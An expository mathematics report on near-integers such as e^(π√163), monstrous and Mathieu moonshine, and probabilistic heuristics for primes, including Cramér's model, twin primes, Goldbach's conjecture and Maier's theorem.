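Ramanujan's e^(π√58), which is about 1.8 × 10^(−7) below a whole number, has a similar explanation even though 58 is not a Heegner number. The system for √−58 has class number 2, and the function that does the work is a relative of j, with 104 and 4,372 in place of 744 and 196,884:

e^(π√58) = 396⁴ − 104 − 4,372/e^(π√58) + …

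The number under the root need not be whole. For example, e^(π√(89/3)) is within 0.00003 of 27,000,042. *A New Family of Almost Identities* (2004) contrasts near-integers of this kind with e^π − π, which "has a good chance to be a genuine arithmetical coincidence". The theta-function argument for e^π − π was not yet widely known then, but the contrast is still fairly sound. That argument leaves unexplained a cancellation that had about a one in ten chance of occurring, whereas the j-function accounts for every digit of e^(π√163).

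In the 1980s the brothers David and Gregory Chudnovsky also used the value −640,320³ to derive a series for 1/π in which each term adds about 14 correct digits. *An Explicit Cubic Ramanujan–Sato Series for 1/π on Γ_0(2)^+ at D=-163* (2026) derives another series for 1/π from the same value.

### Powers of the golden ratio

Some near-integers have a reason that needs only school algebra. The golden ratio, φ = (1 + √5)/2, is about 1.618, and its high powers are close to whole numbers:

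φ^17 = 3,571.00028…
φ^18 = 5,777.99983…
φ^19 = 9,349.00011…

The golden ratio φ is one solution of x² = x + 1. The other is its conjugate, ψ = (1 − √5)/2, which is about −0.618. Let L(n) = φ^n + ψ^n. Since φ² = φ + 1 and ψ² = ψ + 1, each L(n) after the first two is the sum of the two before it. L(0) is 2 and L(1) is 1, so the rest are whole numbers: 3, 4, 7, 11, 18 and so on. Thus φ^n differs from a whole number by exactly ψ^n. Because ψ is between −1 and 0, its powers shrink towards zero and alternate in sign, which is why φ^17 is slightly above a whole number and φ^18 slightly below.

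The power φ^58 misses a whole number by about 7.6 × 10^(−13), almost the same amount as e^(π√163). Taken alone, it would look just as improbable, but φ's conjugate ψ explains it, and φ^59 is closer still. The same argument shows that high powers of a number are close to whole numbers whenever the number solves a polynomial equation with integer coefficients and leading coefficient 1, and its other conjugates all have absolute value less than 1.

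In both cases, a whole number is the sum of a large part and a tiny part, so the large part alone is almost an integer. For φ^n the tiny part is a single power. For e^(π√163) it is the rest of an infinite series, and proving that the total is whole requires a theorem about factorization. Powers of the golden ratio also get as close to integers as we like, whereas 163 is the largest Heegner number, so e^(π√163) is the closest match of its kind.

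### A pattern that stops

e^(π√163) is far closer to a whole number than luck would be likely to bring an arbitrary expression of its length, and there is a reason for this. The example fits the no-coincidence principle, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Hermite already had the theory when he wrote about the twelve 9s and presented them as a consequence of it. The case therefore doesn't show that people who look for the reason behind an unexplained match usually find it. It is still an example of how hard a reason can be to guess from the match itself, since nothing about the decimals suggests unique factorization.

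The same series that explains the 9s also proves that the number isn't an integer. The term 196,884/e^(π√163) is positive and far larger than all later terms combined, so e^(π√163) lies strictly below 640,320³ + 744.

Matt Baker gives another proof, which also shows that e^(π√163) is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Numbers that do solve such an equation are called algebraic. By the Gelfond–Schneider theorem of 1934, α^β is transcendental whenever α and β are algebraic, α is neither 0 nor 1, and β is irrational. Let α = e^(π√163) and β = √−163. Then α^β = e^(163πi) = −1, which is algebraic. Since β is algebraic and irrational, α can't be algebraic, so e^(π√163) is neither a whole number nor a fraction.

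The twelve 9s in e^(π√163) have an explanation, but the number is not whole. Gardner's joke worked because someone who sees the 9s will naturally think either that the number is whole or that the 9s are an accident. A believer in the no-coincidence principle would have been right to reject the accident, but could easily have accepted the false conjecture that the number is whole. The principle implies only that the pattern has a reason, and that reason may make the pattern hold approximately or over a limited range. Gowers therefore raises the number as a complication when he discusses whether π is normal.

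The number 163 is also behind an older pattern that stops. Leonhard Euler noticed that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39. With τ as before, and its conjugate τ′ = (1 − √−163)/2,

n² + n + 41 = (n + τ)(n + τ′).

Suppose an ordinary prime p divides n² + n + 41 = (n + τ)(n + τ′). It cannot divide either factor, because (n + τ)/p and (n + τ′)/p are not in the system. Under unique factorization, this is possible only if p itself splits into two factors, a + bτ and a + bτ′, with b not zero. Multiplying these gives p = a² + ab + 41b², which is then at least 41. So no prime below 41 divides n² + n + 41. For n from 0 to 39, the value is at most 1,601, which is less than 41², and a composite number below 41² must have a prime factor below 41. All forty values are therefore prime. The next value, at n = 40, is 1,681, which is 41².

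## Monstrous moonshine

The coefficient of q in the series for the j-function is 196,884, and 196,883 is the dimension of the smallest space in which the Monster can act. When John McKay noticed this in 1978, nobody knew of any connection between the j-function and the Monster. Many more matches turned up before a proof of the connection came in 1992. Because the explanation came after the pattern, this episode is a better test of the no-coincidence principle than the 9s in e^(π√163), which Hermite could already explain when he wrote about them.

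### The Monster and its dimensions

A group is a collection of symmetries in which combining two symmetries, or undoing one, always gives a symmetry in the collection. A square has eight: four rotations (counting the one that leaves everything in place) and four reflections. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers do into primes. *Monstrous Moonshine*, Gannon's survey of the subject's first twenty-five years, lists 18 infinite families of finite simple groups and 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no family. The largest sporadic group is the Monster, with about 8 × 10^53 symmetries. Bernd Fischer and Robert Griess independently found evidence for it in 1973, and Griess proved in 1980 that it exists.

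A representation of a group turns each of its symmetries into a linear transformation of some space, such as a rotation or reflection. For example, the symmetries of a square act on the plane, which gives a two-dimensional representation. Every group also has a trivial one-dimensional representation in which nothing moves. A representation is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones. The Monster has 194 irreducible representations, whose dimensions begin 1, 196,883, 21,296,876 and 842,609,326 and rise to about 2.6 × 10^26. The group's structure determines these dimensions, so they can't be adjusted to fit a pattern.

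### Ogg's fifteen primes

The number of symmetries in the Monster is

The monster group has order 2^46 × 3^20 × 5^9 × 7^6 × 11² × 13³ × 17 × 19 × 23 × 29 × 31 × 41 × 47 × 59 × 71.

Jacques Tits gave this number in a lecture in Paris in January 1975. According to *Supersingular Elliptic Curves and Moonshine* (Aricheta, 2018), Andrew Ogg was in the audience and recognised the 15 primes because he had just obtained the same list in a different subject.

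Ogg's list comes from the j-function. If we replace whole numbers by their remainders after division by a prime p, a finite number of values of j are "supersingular", a technical condition on the elliptic curves that correspond to the grids of the previous section. Some supersingular values are remainders themselves, and others exist only if we add a square root for a remainder that lacks one. Ogg's primes are those for which every supersingular value is a remainder. The prime 71 is on the list because all seven of its supersingular values are remainders, while 37 is excluded because two of its three need a square root of 15.

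He had proved that these are also the primes for which a certain surface has genus zero, meaning that it has no holes and is topologically a sphere. To build the surface, we take the half-plane on which j is defined and glue together any two points if some member of a group called Γ0(p)+ carries one to the other.

In 1975 it was reasonable to suspect that the match was a coincidence. Every prime up to 31 both divides the size of the Monster and is supersingular, but this is unremarkable, since small primes tend to divide the size of any huge group and have only a few supersingular values. The agreement on the nine primes from 37 to 71 is more striking. Both lists include 41, 47, 59 and 71 and leave out 37, 43, 53, 61 and 67. If each prime independently had an even chance of being on either list, the lists would agree on all nine about one time in 500. Both lists also stop at 71. However,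 there are 26 sporadic groups and many finite lists of primes in number theory, so there were many chances for a match to occur by accident. Ogg offered a bottle of Jack Daniel's to anyone who could explain the match.

### One sum, then several

McKay's observation followed in November 1978. Klarreich (2015), in *Mathematicians Chase Moonshine's Shadow*, points out that mathematicians were not yet sure the Monster existed, so the right side of 196,884 = 196,883 + 1 came from a hypothetical object.

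Two unrelated six-digit numbers agree to within 1 about one time in 200,000. But mathematics may well have 600 notable six-digit numbers, and among that many we should expect about one such pair by luck. The equation alone was about as impressive as some of the matches that Press generated.

McKay told John Thompson, an expert on finite groups, who looked at the next coefficients of the series. (According to Duncan and Swisher (2026), in *Modular Functions and the Monstrous Exponents*, McKay said that Fischer's daughter was the first to look beyond 196,884.) The sums continue:

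21,493,760 = 21,296,876 + 196,883 + 1
864,299,970 = 842,609,326 + 21,296,876 + 2 × 196,883 + 2 × 1

Any whole number can be written as a sum of dimensions, because 1 is one of them. These sums are significant only because they have few terms. Adding up at most three of the first three dimensions, with repeats allowed, gives about 20 totals, so a random number around 21 million has about a one-in-a-million chance of being one of them. Adding up at most six of the first four gives about 210 totals, so a random number around 864 million has about a one-in-four-million chance. The chance of both matches is around one in a trillion, which is too small to be explained by any reasonable count of the patterns people might have noticed.

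Thompson concluded that there should be an infinite series of spaces on which the Monster acts, with the coefficients of J = j − 744 as their dimensions. He also saw how to test the idea further. We can write a linear transformation as a square array of numbers, and the sum of the numbers on its diagonal is the trace. For the element of the group that does nothing, the trace is the dimension, but other elements have other traces. The Monster has two classes of elements that undo themselves when repeated. For the larger class, called 2B, the traces on the first four irreducible representations are 1, 275, −2,324 and 12,974. If we combine them in the proportions that the dimensions already fixed, we get the following:

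| Representations combined | Dimension | Trace of a 2B element |
|---|---|---|
| 1st + 2nd | 196,884 | 1 + 275 = 276 |
| 1st + 2nd + 3rd | 21,493,760 | 1 + 275 − 2,324 = −2,048 |
| 2 × 1st + 2 × 2nd + 3rd + 4th | 864,299,970 | 2 + 550 − 2,324 + 12,974 = 11,202 |

Multiplying out (1 − q)^24 (1 − q³)^24 (1 − q⁵)^24 … and dividing by q gives

1/q − 24 + 276q − 2,048q² + 11,202q³ − …

This is another classical function of the same family as j. Its constant term, like the 744 in j, does not matter for the comparison. If Thompson's sums had been accidents, there would have been no reason for a different column of the Monster's character table to produce a known function.

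### The 1979 conjecture

John Conway and Simon Norton carried out this test for every element of the Monster, as far as the q^10 term, and reported in *Monstrous Moonshine* (1979) that the results "fully justify" Thompson's idea. The word "moonshine" suggests both idle talk and illegal distilling. In his survey, Gannon explains that Conway and Norton were "distilling information illegally" from the Monster's table of traces.

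For each element g, the series with these traces as coefficients is now called the McKay–Thompson series T_g. A function that is unchanged by a group of transformations of the half-plane can be treated as a function on the surface formed by gluing equivalent points together. If this surface is a sphere, the group has genus zero, and all the functions on the surface are ratios of polynomials in a single function, called the Hauptmodul. A surface with holes needs at least two functions to generate the rest. Conway and Norton conjectured that every T_g is the Hauptmodul of a genus-zero group, and they specified the group for each element.

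There are 171 different McKay–Thompson series. According to Gannon, 616 of the 6,486 genus-zero groups of the relevant type have a Hauptmodul with whole-number coefficients, so most of these functions do not come from the Monster. The genus-zero condition is also restrictive, and *Umbral Moonshine* (2012) argues that it distinguishes moonshine from the many other, more ordinary connections between finite groups and functions like j.

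The conjecture also covered Ogg's match. For every prime p dividing the Monster's size, an element of order p corresponds to the group Γ0(p)+, whose surface Ogg had shown to be a sphere. Conway and Norton also noticed that the last entry in a published table of genus-zero groups is for 119, which is the largest order of any element of the Monster. All but three of the table's genus-zero cases correspond to elements of the Monster, and Conway and Norton called the exceptions "ghost elements".

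Conway and Norton's 1979 paper "Monstrous Moonshine" listed Ogg's and McKay's observations among those "now known not to be mere coincidences". Conway and Norton had not proved their conjecture, and nobody had yet proved that the Monster existed. But hundreds of coefficients had come out right with no freedom to adjust them, which justified their confidence under any reasonable count of the opportunities for coincidence.

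Checking ten coefficients for each element did not prove that the pattern continued forever, and even a pattern with a good reason can stop, as e^(π√163) shows. Thompson reduced part of this problem to a finite calculation. Using his results, A. O. L. Atkin, Paul Fong and Stephen Smith proved by computer that every coefficient is a sum of the Monster's irreducible traces, or at least a difference of two such sums. The pattern therefore held for every coefficient, but the proof did not indicate what the Monster was acting on.

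### The module

Igor Frenkel, James Lepowsky and Arne Meurman announced in November 1983 that they had built the missing spaces. They started from the Leech lattice, an exceptionally symmetrical arrangement of points in 24 dimensions in which each point has 196,560 nearest neighbours.

This number is suspiciously close to 196,884, and the difference of 324 has a simple explanation. Counting the lattice points by distance gives a series that begins 1 + 196,560q² + …. By a standard theorem, dividing this series by the product q(1 − q)^24 (1 − q²)^24 (1 − q³)^24 … gives J + 24. The reciprocal of the product begins 1/q + 24 + 324q + …, so the coefficient of q in J + 24 is 196,560 + 324 = 196,884.

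Frenkel, Lepowsky and Meurman's construction removes the unwanted 24 and enlarges the symmetry group from that of the lattice to exactly the Monster. The result, the moonshine module, is a vertex operator algebra, an infinite-dimensional space with infinitely many ways of multiplying its elements. The algebra's rules come from the physics of strings that merge and split.

The module also explains the 1 in McKay's equation. Griess had constructed the Monster as the symmetries of a 196,883-dimensional algebra. The first interesting level of the module is that algebra with an identity element added, which behaves like the number 1 under multiplication. Every symmetry leaves the identity unchanged, so its multiples form the one-dimensional trivial representation.

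A later theorem of Yongchang Zhu also explains why the dimensions are the coefficients of J. For a large class of vertex operator algebras, the series whose coefficients are the dimensions of the levels must have symmetries like those of j. For the moonshine module, the series has all the symmetries of j itself. J is the only series with those symmetries that begins with 1/q, has no constant term and is finite everywhere inside the half-plane.

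The moonshine module explained McKay's and Thompson's sums but left most of the conjecture open. Frenkel, Lepowsky and Meurman could identify T_g for some elements of the Monster, but nobody had shown that the traces for all the others gave the functions Conway and Norton had predicted.

### Borcherds's proof

Richard Borcherds completed the proof in 1992. He combined the module with a two-dimensional lattice and used the result to construct what he called the monster Lie algebra. A Lie algebra is a kind of algebra that usually describes continuous symmetries. This one is infinite-dimensional, but it splits into finite-dimensional pieces labelled by pairs of whole numbers (m, n). The no-ghost theorem from string theory shows that the piece (m, n) is a copy of one level of the module, so its dimension is the coefficient of q^(mn) in J, written a_mn.

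Lie algebras of this type obey a denominator identity, which equates a product over the pieces with a sum. For the monster Lie algebra it says

(1/p) × ∏ (1 − p^m q^n)^(a_mn) = J(p) − J(q),

where the product runs over m = 1, 2, 3, … and all whole numbers n, and J(p) means 1/p + 196,884p + 21,493,760p² + ….

The right-hand side has no term that contains both p and q, so all such terms on the left must cancel. This gives equations for the coefficients. Consider the term pq². Because of the factor 1/p in front, it comes from p²q² in the product, which can arise in three ways. The factor with m = n = 2 contributes −a_4. Multiplying p/q by pq³ contributes a_3. Choosing two of the a_1 copies of pq contributes a_1(a_1 − 1)/2. The total must be zero, so

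a_4 = a_3 + a_1(a_1 − 1)/2 = 864,299,970 + 19,381,556,286 = 20,245,856,256,

which is indeed the next coefficient of J.

The Monster acts on this Lie algebra, so a version of the identity holds with traces in place of dimensions. The equation for a_4 becomes

a_4(g) = a_3(g) + (a_1(g)² − a_1(g²))/2,

where g² is the element g applied twice. For a 2B element, g² does nothing, so a_1(g²) is 196,884. The formula gives 11,202 + (276² − 196,884)/2 = −49,152, which is the next coefficient of the product above.

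Conway and Norton had already noticed that equations of this kind determine every coefficient from those of q, q², q³ and q⁵. Their proposed functions obeyed the same equations, so Borcherds had to compare only a few early coefficients for each class of elements (five, according to Gannon), and all of them matched.

### Verified or explained?

Borcherds's last step checks a finite list, and mathematicians criticised it for that reason. Gannon writes that it gives "little insight" into why the series have genus zero, since the check comes at the point where the argument connects the traces to the Hauptmoduls. *On the Relationship between the Uniqueness of the Moonshine Module* likewise concludes that the origin of the genus-zero property "remains obscure".

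Each T_g begins with 1/q, so it is infinite at one point of its surface. If it is infinite nowhere else, it takes every value exactly once, and a surface with such a function must be a sphere. So the puzzle is why none of the 171 functions is infinite at a second point.

Chris Cummins and Gannon (1997) replaced the coefficient check with a general theorem about modular equations, which relate a function's value at one point to its value at a multiple of that point. The double-angle formula cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1 is one example, and J(τ) and J(2τ) satisfy a more complicated polynomial equation. As *Generalized Moonshine I* (2008) describes the theorem, a series that satisfies enough such equations must be either a Hauptmodul or one of a few degenerate functions that resemble sines and cosines. Borcherds's identities provide the equations, so genus zero follows. The theorem improves on the check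 because it would work equally well for a function that was not on any list. But it raises the question of why the Monster's traces satisfy so many equations.

Duncan and Igor Frenkel took another approach in *Rademacher sums, moonshine and gravity* (2009). We can try to make a function with a given group of symmetries by starting with 1/q and adding all the versions of it that the group produces. This infinite sum needs careful handling, and the result may not have the intended symmetry. *TASI Lectures on Moonshine* (2018) describes the genus-zero property as equivalent to this construction working and giving T_g, up to a constant. Every T_g is then the simplest function one could build from its group. The same idea later helped mathematicians find moonshine for other groups, where the functions are of a different kind and the original wording no longer applies, which suggests that the restatement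 captured something important about moonshine.

*BPS Algebras, Genus Zero, and the Heterotic Monster* (Paquette, Persson and Volpato, 2017) gives a physical explanation that addresses a gap in the usual one. In conformal field theory, the branch of physics that vertex operator algebras come from, one expects T_g to be unchanged by certain transformations with whole-number entries. Conway and Norton's groups often contain further transformations, and without them many of the surfaces would not be spheres. The paper puts the moonshine module into a model of a heterotic string in which one dimension of space is a circle. The further transformations are symmetries of this model, and the Hauptmodul property follows from how a count of certain states behaves at the extreme values of the model's parameters.

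They present this only as a possible interpretation. Their argument gives a reason for the property, but it starts from a string model they chose because it contains the Monster's module. *Fricke Lie algebras and the genus zero property in Moonshine* (2017) gives a simpler proof for some cases but still finds no "satisfactory global explanation" for why genus-zero functions appear. Gannon separates the questions of why functions like j appear at all, why they have genus zero, and what the Monster has to do with it. He considers the Monster's role the least understood.

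### Does Ogg get his explanation?

According to *The Jack Daniels Problem* (Duncan and Ono, 2014), most experts think that Borcherds's proof answers Ogg's question, though Borcherds has not claimed the bottle of whiskey Ogg offered for an answer. Duncan and Ono show that the proof settles one direction, that every prime dividing the Monster's size is on Ogg's list. If a prime p divides the Monster's size, the Monster has an element of order p whose T_g is the Hauptmodul for Γ0(p)+. The surface defined by Γ0(p)+ must then be a sphere, so p is on the list. This is why 37 and 43 cannot divide the size of the Monster.

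This argument doesn't explain the harder direction, why every prime on Ogg's list should divide the Monster's size, so Aricheta calls the match only "partly explained". Duncan and Ono argue heuristically that the Hauptmodul for each prime on the list should have a simple formula in terms of theta functions, and that functions with such formulas tend to be McKay–Thompson series. They ask whether all this is a completely satisfactory solution and answer "Maybe or maybe not". Sankaran (2020), in *A supersingular coincidence*, describes the bottle as still unclaimed.

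Other groups show the same pattern. Aricheta replaces j by related functions and finds that the corresponding list for the number 2 is 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 31 and 47. These are exactly the odd primes that divide the size of the Baby Monster, the second-largest sporadic group. A similar match holds for the largest of Fischer's groups. These groups all sit inside the Monster in closely related ways, so the new matches are not independent of Ogg's. Still, they make it very unlikely that his was an accident.

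The exponents in the prime factorization of the Monster's size are a newer problem. Duncan and Holly Swisher's result amounts to the rule that, for a prime p above 3 on Ogg's list, the exponent is 12/(p − 1) rounded up, then tripled if p − 1 divides 12. This correctly gives 9 for 5, 6 for 7, 2 for 11, 3 for 13 and 1 for all the larger primes. For 2 and 3 the rule gives 36 and 18, while the true exponents are 46 and 20. Duncan and Swisher derive the rule's numbers from properties of the j-function and of supersingular curves, then compare them with the exponents in the Monster's known size. This proves that the numbers match the exponents for primes above 3 but doesn't show why the Monster should follow the rule. The rule gets only four exponents larger than 1 right and misses the two largest, so it could still be a coincidence in the sense of the first section.

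### The Mathieu group

In 2010 Tohru Eguchi, Hirosi Ooguri and Yuji Tachikawa found a match much like McKay's. They were studying strings on K3 surfaces, four-dimensional shapes that physicists use to model hidden dimensions of space. A function that counts the states of such a string contains the series

2q^(−1/8) × (−1 + 45q + 231q² + 770q³ + 2,277q⁴ + …).

The numbers 45, 231, 770 and 2,277 are all dimensions of irreducible representations of M24, a sporadic group of 244,823,040 permutations of 24 objects. The irreducible representations of M24 have only 20 different dimensions, 19 of them below 6,000. The probability that four unrelated numbers of these sizes would all be among those dimensions is less than one in ten million. There was less room for luck than with McKay's original equation, because each number matches a single dimension rather than a sum of dimensions.

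Several groups of researchers then worked out the traces that should go with each element of M24, as Conway and Norton had done for the Monster. Gannon proved in *Much ado about Mathieu* (2012) that these numbers are the traces of actual representations at every level, so the infinite-dimensional module exists. But the proof doesn't build the module out of K3 surfaces, so it leaves open why they are connected to M24. Mathieu moonshine is in much the same position as monstrous moonshine was before Frenkel, Lepowsky and Meurman constructed the Monster's module.

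That was still the position in 2025. *Mock Modularity Of Twisted Index In CHL Models* (2025) describes the states of a string on a K3 surface as a good candidate for the module. It also reports strong evidence, but no proof, for an extended form of the conjecture that involves pairs of elements. In *Rational K3 Homotopy and the Largest Mathieu Group*, Carta, Duncan and He (2025) constructed a vertex algebra that is connected to K3 surfaces and has an action of M24, but it is the wrong one because, for some elements of M24, its functions do not specialise to those of Mathieu moonshine.

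The starting point was a new match. The ranks of the rational homotopy groups of a K3 surface, which measure the essentially different ways of wrapping spheres around it, begin 22, 252, 3,520 and 57,960. Both 252 and 3,520 are dimensions of irreducible representations of M24, and 22 is one less than another. Carta and his co-authors prove that every rank after the first is the dimension of a representation that fits a single recipe. This is weaker evidence than the 2010 match because all the ranks follow from the polynomial 1 − 22x + x², so they are not independent. For the higher ranks, the proof works largely because the numbers grow so fast.

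### The other 163

McKay noticed two matches between moonshine and E8, an exceptional continuous group of dimension 248. The first involves the cube root of the j-function, which begins, apart from a power of q, 1 + 248q + 4,124q² + …. The coefficient 4,124 is 3,875 + 248 + 1, a sum of dimensions of representations of E8. Victor Kac and Lepowsky explained this almost at once. The second match, which may never have an explanation, concerns the smaller of the Monster's two classes of elements of order 2. The product of any two elements in this class falls into one of nine classes, whose elements have orders 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6. These are exactly the labels on a standard diagram for E8, and nobody knew why when Gannon wrote his survey.

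The most tantalising of these matches involves 163, the largest Heegner number. Some of the 171 McKay–Thompson series are sums and differences of others. Conway and Norton list eight such relations, and Atkin showed that there are no more, which leaves 171 − 8 = 163 independent series.

The j-function underlies both appearances of 163, so a connection isn't far-fetched. *The 163 Dimensions of the Moonshine Functions* reports that McKay called the match a "delicious coincidence" and that Norton thought it might be merely a coincidence. In *163 and the Monster*, Ronan says that nobody yet knows whether the two appearances are directly connected.

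The match looks weak when we count the chances there were for one like it. If the number of relations could as easily have been anything from 0 to 20, it would have been 8 about one time in twenty. The Monster also has many other counts, such as its 194 irreducible representations and the largest order of its elements, 119, that people could have compared with famous numbers. The timing of the guess counts slightly in the match's favour, because Conway and Norton seem to have picked 163 when they knew of only five of the eight relations, which would have left 166. They write that Atkin verified their "guess" of 163, and they credit him with discovering the other three relations. They don't say why they picked 163, but if it was because 163 is a Heegner number, they made a prediction that could have failed, and it came true.

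## Treating the primes as random

So far, this report has used random models to measure how surprising a known match is. Number theorists also use them to predict patterns before anyone has found or proved them.

When nothing suggests a link between two events, the natural guess for the probability that both happen is the product of their probabilities. By the prime number theorem, about one number in log n is prime near a large number n, where log is the natural logarithm. Near a billion, that is about one in 21. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. If whether n is prime is unrelated to whether n + 2 is prime, both are prime with probability about 1/(log n)², and adding this up over all n gives a predicted number of twin primes.

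The same reasoning predicts infinitely many primes n for which n + 1 is also prime, but there is only one, n = 2, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Predictions made this way assume that no such obstacle exists, so finding one invalidates them.

### Cramér's model

Gauss found the density 1/log n by counting primes. Soundararajan (2006) describes how Gauss split the numbers up to three million into blocks of a hundred and tabulated how many blocks had no primes, how many had one, and so on. In the 1930s the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér turned the density into a random model, in which each number n from 3 upwards is "prime" with probability 1/log n, independently of the others. InScight's *Patterns In Primes Via Probability* describes the model as drawing one ball from each of a row of numbered urns, where n counts as prime if the ball from urn n is red.

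The usual procedure is to prove that something holds for almost every such random sequence, then conjecture that it holds for the real primes. The blog post *Goldbach a curious conjecture* (2019) calls this inference "interesting nonsense", since the primes are a fixed sequence. But the procedure gives numerical predictions, such as Cramér's that the largest gaps between consecutive primes near n are about (log n)² long. One of the most extreme gaps known, which follows the prime 1,693,182,318,746,371, is 1,132 long, compared with a (log n)² of about 1,230.

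Treating divisibility by different primes as independent gives an estimate for the density of the primes that is 12 percent too high. A number n is prime if no prime up to √n divides it. The probability that n is not divisible by 2 is 1/2, by 3 is 2/3, by 5 is 4/5, and so on. Ekedahl, in *Prime number heuristics*, multiplies these probabilities and gets about 1.12/log n, instead of 1/log n. Each factor is right, but divisibility by different primes is not quite independent when the primes are large compared with n.

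### Correcting for small divisors

Cramér's model produces about as many even primes as odd ones. To correct the model for twin primes, one calculates how often each small prime p divides neither n nor n + 2, and compares that with how often this would happen if divisibility of n by p and divisibility of n + 2 by p were independent.

For p = 2, n and n + 2 are both odd half the time, where independence would give a quarter, so the prediction doubles. For p = 3, neither is a multiple of 3 one time in three, where independence would give 4/9, so the prediction is multiplied by 3/4. For larger p the factor is (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)², which quickly approaches 1 as p grows. The product of all these factors is 1.3203…, so there should be about 32 percent more twin primes than Cramér's model predicts. *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's probabilistic model for primes* (Pintz, 2007) notes that the result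 is the formula G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood had conjectured on a completely different basis.

Goldbach's conjecture needs a slightly different correction. An even number N is a sum of two primes if n and N − n are both prime for some n. If p doesn't divide N, then n and N − n can't both be multiples of p, and the factor is the same as for twin primes. If p does divide N, either both are multiples of p or neither is, and the factor is p/(p − 1). For N = 1,000,000, the factors are 2 for p = 2, 3/4 for p = 3, 5/4 for p = 5, 35/36 for p = 7, and so on, and their product is about 1.76.

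| Quantity | Cramér's model | Corrected model | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin prime pairs below 100,000,000 | 333,530 | 440,367 | 440,312 |
| Ways to write 1,000,000 as a sum of two primes | 3,077 | 5,417 | 5,402 |
| Ways to write 100,000,000 as a sum of two primes | 165,629 | 291,579 | 291,400 |

For 1,000,000 the corrected model is off by 15, whereas an error of about 74 would be typical if each candidate pair were an independent draw. The corrections also explain why the number of pairs varies so much from one even number to the next. For example, 90 can be written as a sum of two primes in nine ways, but 88 and 92 in only four ways each, mostly because 90 is a multiple of 3, which doubles the prediction.

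The model also gives a chance that Goldbach's conjecture is false. Tomás Oliveira e Silva, Siegfried Herzog and Silvio Pardi have checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18 by computer. Beyond that, the corrected model predicts at least 1.4 × 10^15 pairs for every even number. (Powers of 2 have the fewest for their size, because they have no odd prime factors to raise the count.) If the expected number of pairs is m, the chance of getting none is at most e^(−m). For the first unchecked number, that is less than one in 10^(600 trillion), and the chances for larger even numbers shrink so fast that including them all makes no noticeable difference. Almost all the risk was in the small numbers, so someone who had checked only as far as 10,000 could already have put the chance of a later counterexample below one in 10^30.

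These figures give the chance that the conjecture is false if the model is right. They are not the overall probability that it is false, because they leave out the possibility that the model is wrong, which is the only serious doubt left. Gowers's argument for believing Goldbach's conjecture is largely about that doubt.

### Sums of powers

The same method works for equations such as x³ + y³ = z³ in positive whole numbers. There are about N³ triples of numbers around size N. For each one, x³ + y³ − z³ has size roughly N³, so it is zero about one time in N³. Each doubling of N should therefore add about the same number of solutions, and the total up to N should grow like log N. The expected number of solutions to a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ also grows like log N, because the effects of the extra unknown and the higher power cancel.

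The cubes have no solutions. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, estimate that a random model would produce about three with numbers up to a million, and the chance of finding none is then about 5 percent. That is suspicious but not decisive. The real reason comes from the algebra. If a³ + b³ = c³, then

(a(b³ + c³))³ − (b(a³ + c³))³ = (c(a³ − b³))³,

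which is another solution once the terms are rearranged. So one solution would produce an endless chain of them, and solutions of different sizes are not independent. Euler's eighteenth-century proof runs the other way and shows that any solution would lead to a smaller one. Since positive whole numbers cannot keep shrinking, there are none. The estimated probability that a solution exists drops from 1 to 0.

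For the fourth powers, the model was right and Euler was wrong. He conjectured in 1769 that there were no solutions. In 1988 Noam Elkies proved that there are infinitely many, and Roger Frye used a supercomputer to find the smallest:

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

A rough count that ignores remainders gives an expected 1.3 solutions with d up to 422,481, so the smallest solution is about as large as the random model predicts. Someone in 1980 who had searched up to 100,000 without success could easily have agreed with Euler that there were none. The random model gave the same forecast for both equations, and distinguishing them required a fact about one of them. Christiano and colleagues regard the cubes as exceptional and say that a forecast of a few rare solutions is typically correct.

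Fermat's last theorem, for powers above the third, is an easier case because the expected number of solutions is small even over infinitely many candidates. A first estimate gives a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ a 2.8 percent chance of having any solution. Ruling out a = 6 by hand lowers this to 2.3 percent. Solutions come in families, since doubling all three numbers in one gives another, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to 1.4 percent. Sums of two fourth powers and single fourth powers both cluster at the lower end of the relevant range, which raises it to 1.7 percent. A fourth power always leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which raises it to 2.2 percent. None of these changes matters much, and a modest search of small cases leaves about a one in 10,000 chance that a solution exists.

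The model does worse if the exponents may differ. With every exponent at least 4, it predicts only finitely many solutions, but there are infinitely many. For example, multiplying 1 + 2⁴ = 17 by 17⁴ gives 17⁴ + 34⁴ = 17⁵, and multiplying 1 + 2⁵ = 33 by 33⁵ gives 33⁵ + 66⁵ = 33⁶. The three terms in each of these solutions share a large common factor. If we require the numbers to have no common factor, this construction fails and the prediction is plausible again.

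### Maier's short intervals

In 1985, Helmut Maier proved that Cramér's model makes a false prediction about how many primes lie in short intervals. For intervals from x to x + (log x)^λ, with any fixed λ above 2, the model predicts with probability 1 that the ratio of the number of primes to the interval's length divided by log x tends to 1 as x grows. Maier showed that, however large λ is, some intervals arbitrarily far out contain too many primes by a fixed proportion, and others contain too few. Mathematicians already knew that the model failed for questions about small divisors, but according to Pintz, they generally believed until then that it worked for counting primes in intervals.

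The reason is the 12 percent error from above. Let x be a multiple of every prime up to z. Then x + k has a prime factor no larger than z exactly when k does. For k up to z², the only values without such a factor are 1 and the primes between z and z², and there are about z²/(2 log z) of those. If divisibility by different primes were independent, there would be about 0.56z²/log z, so the interval just after x has about 11 percent fewer candidates for primes than independence predicts. Maier then showed that, averaged over many such x, the candidates are prime at the usual rate, so at least some of these intervals, which have length around (log x)², contain about 11 percent too few primes. For intervals of length around (log x)^λ with λ near 2.76, the same calculation gives about 1 percent too many, and the discrepancy keeps shrinking as λ grows.

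Andrew Granville corrects Cramér's model by treating every number with a small prime factor as composite and picking the primes at random from the rest. Pintz points out that this corrected model was available as soon as Cramér's was, and that Alexander Buchstab worked out the irregular spacing of the remaining numbers in 1937. Mathematicians could therefore have predicted Maier's theorem decades before he proved it.

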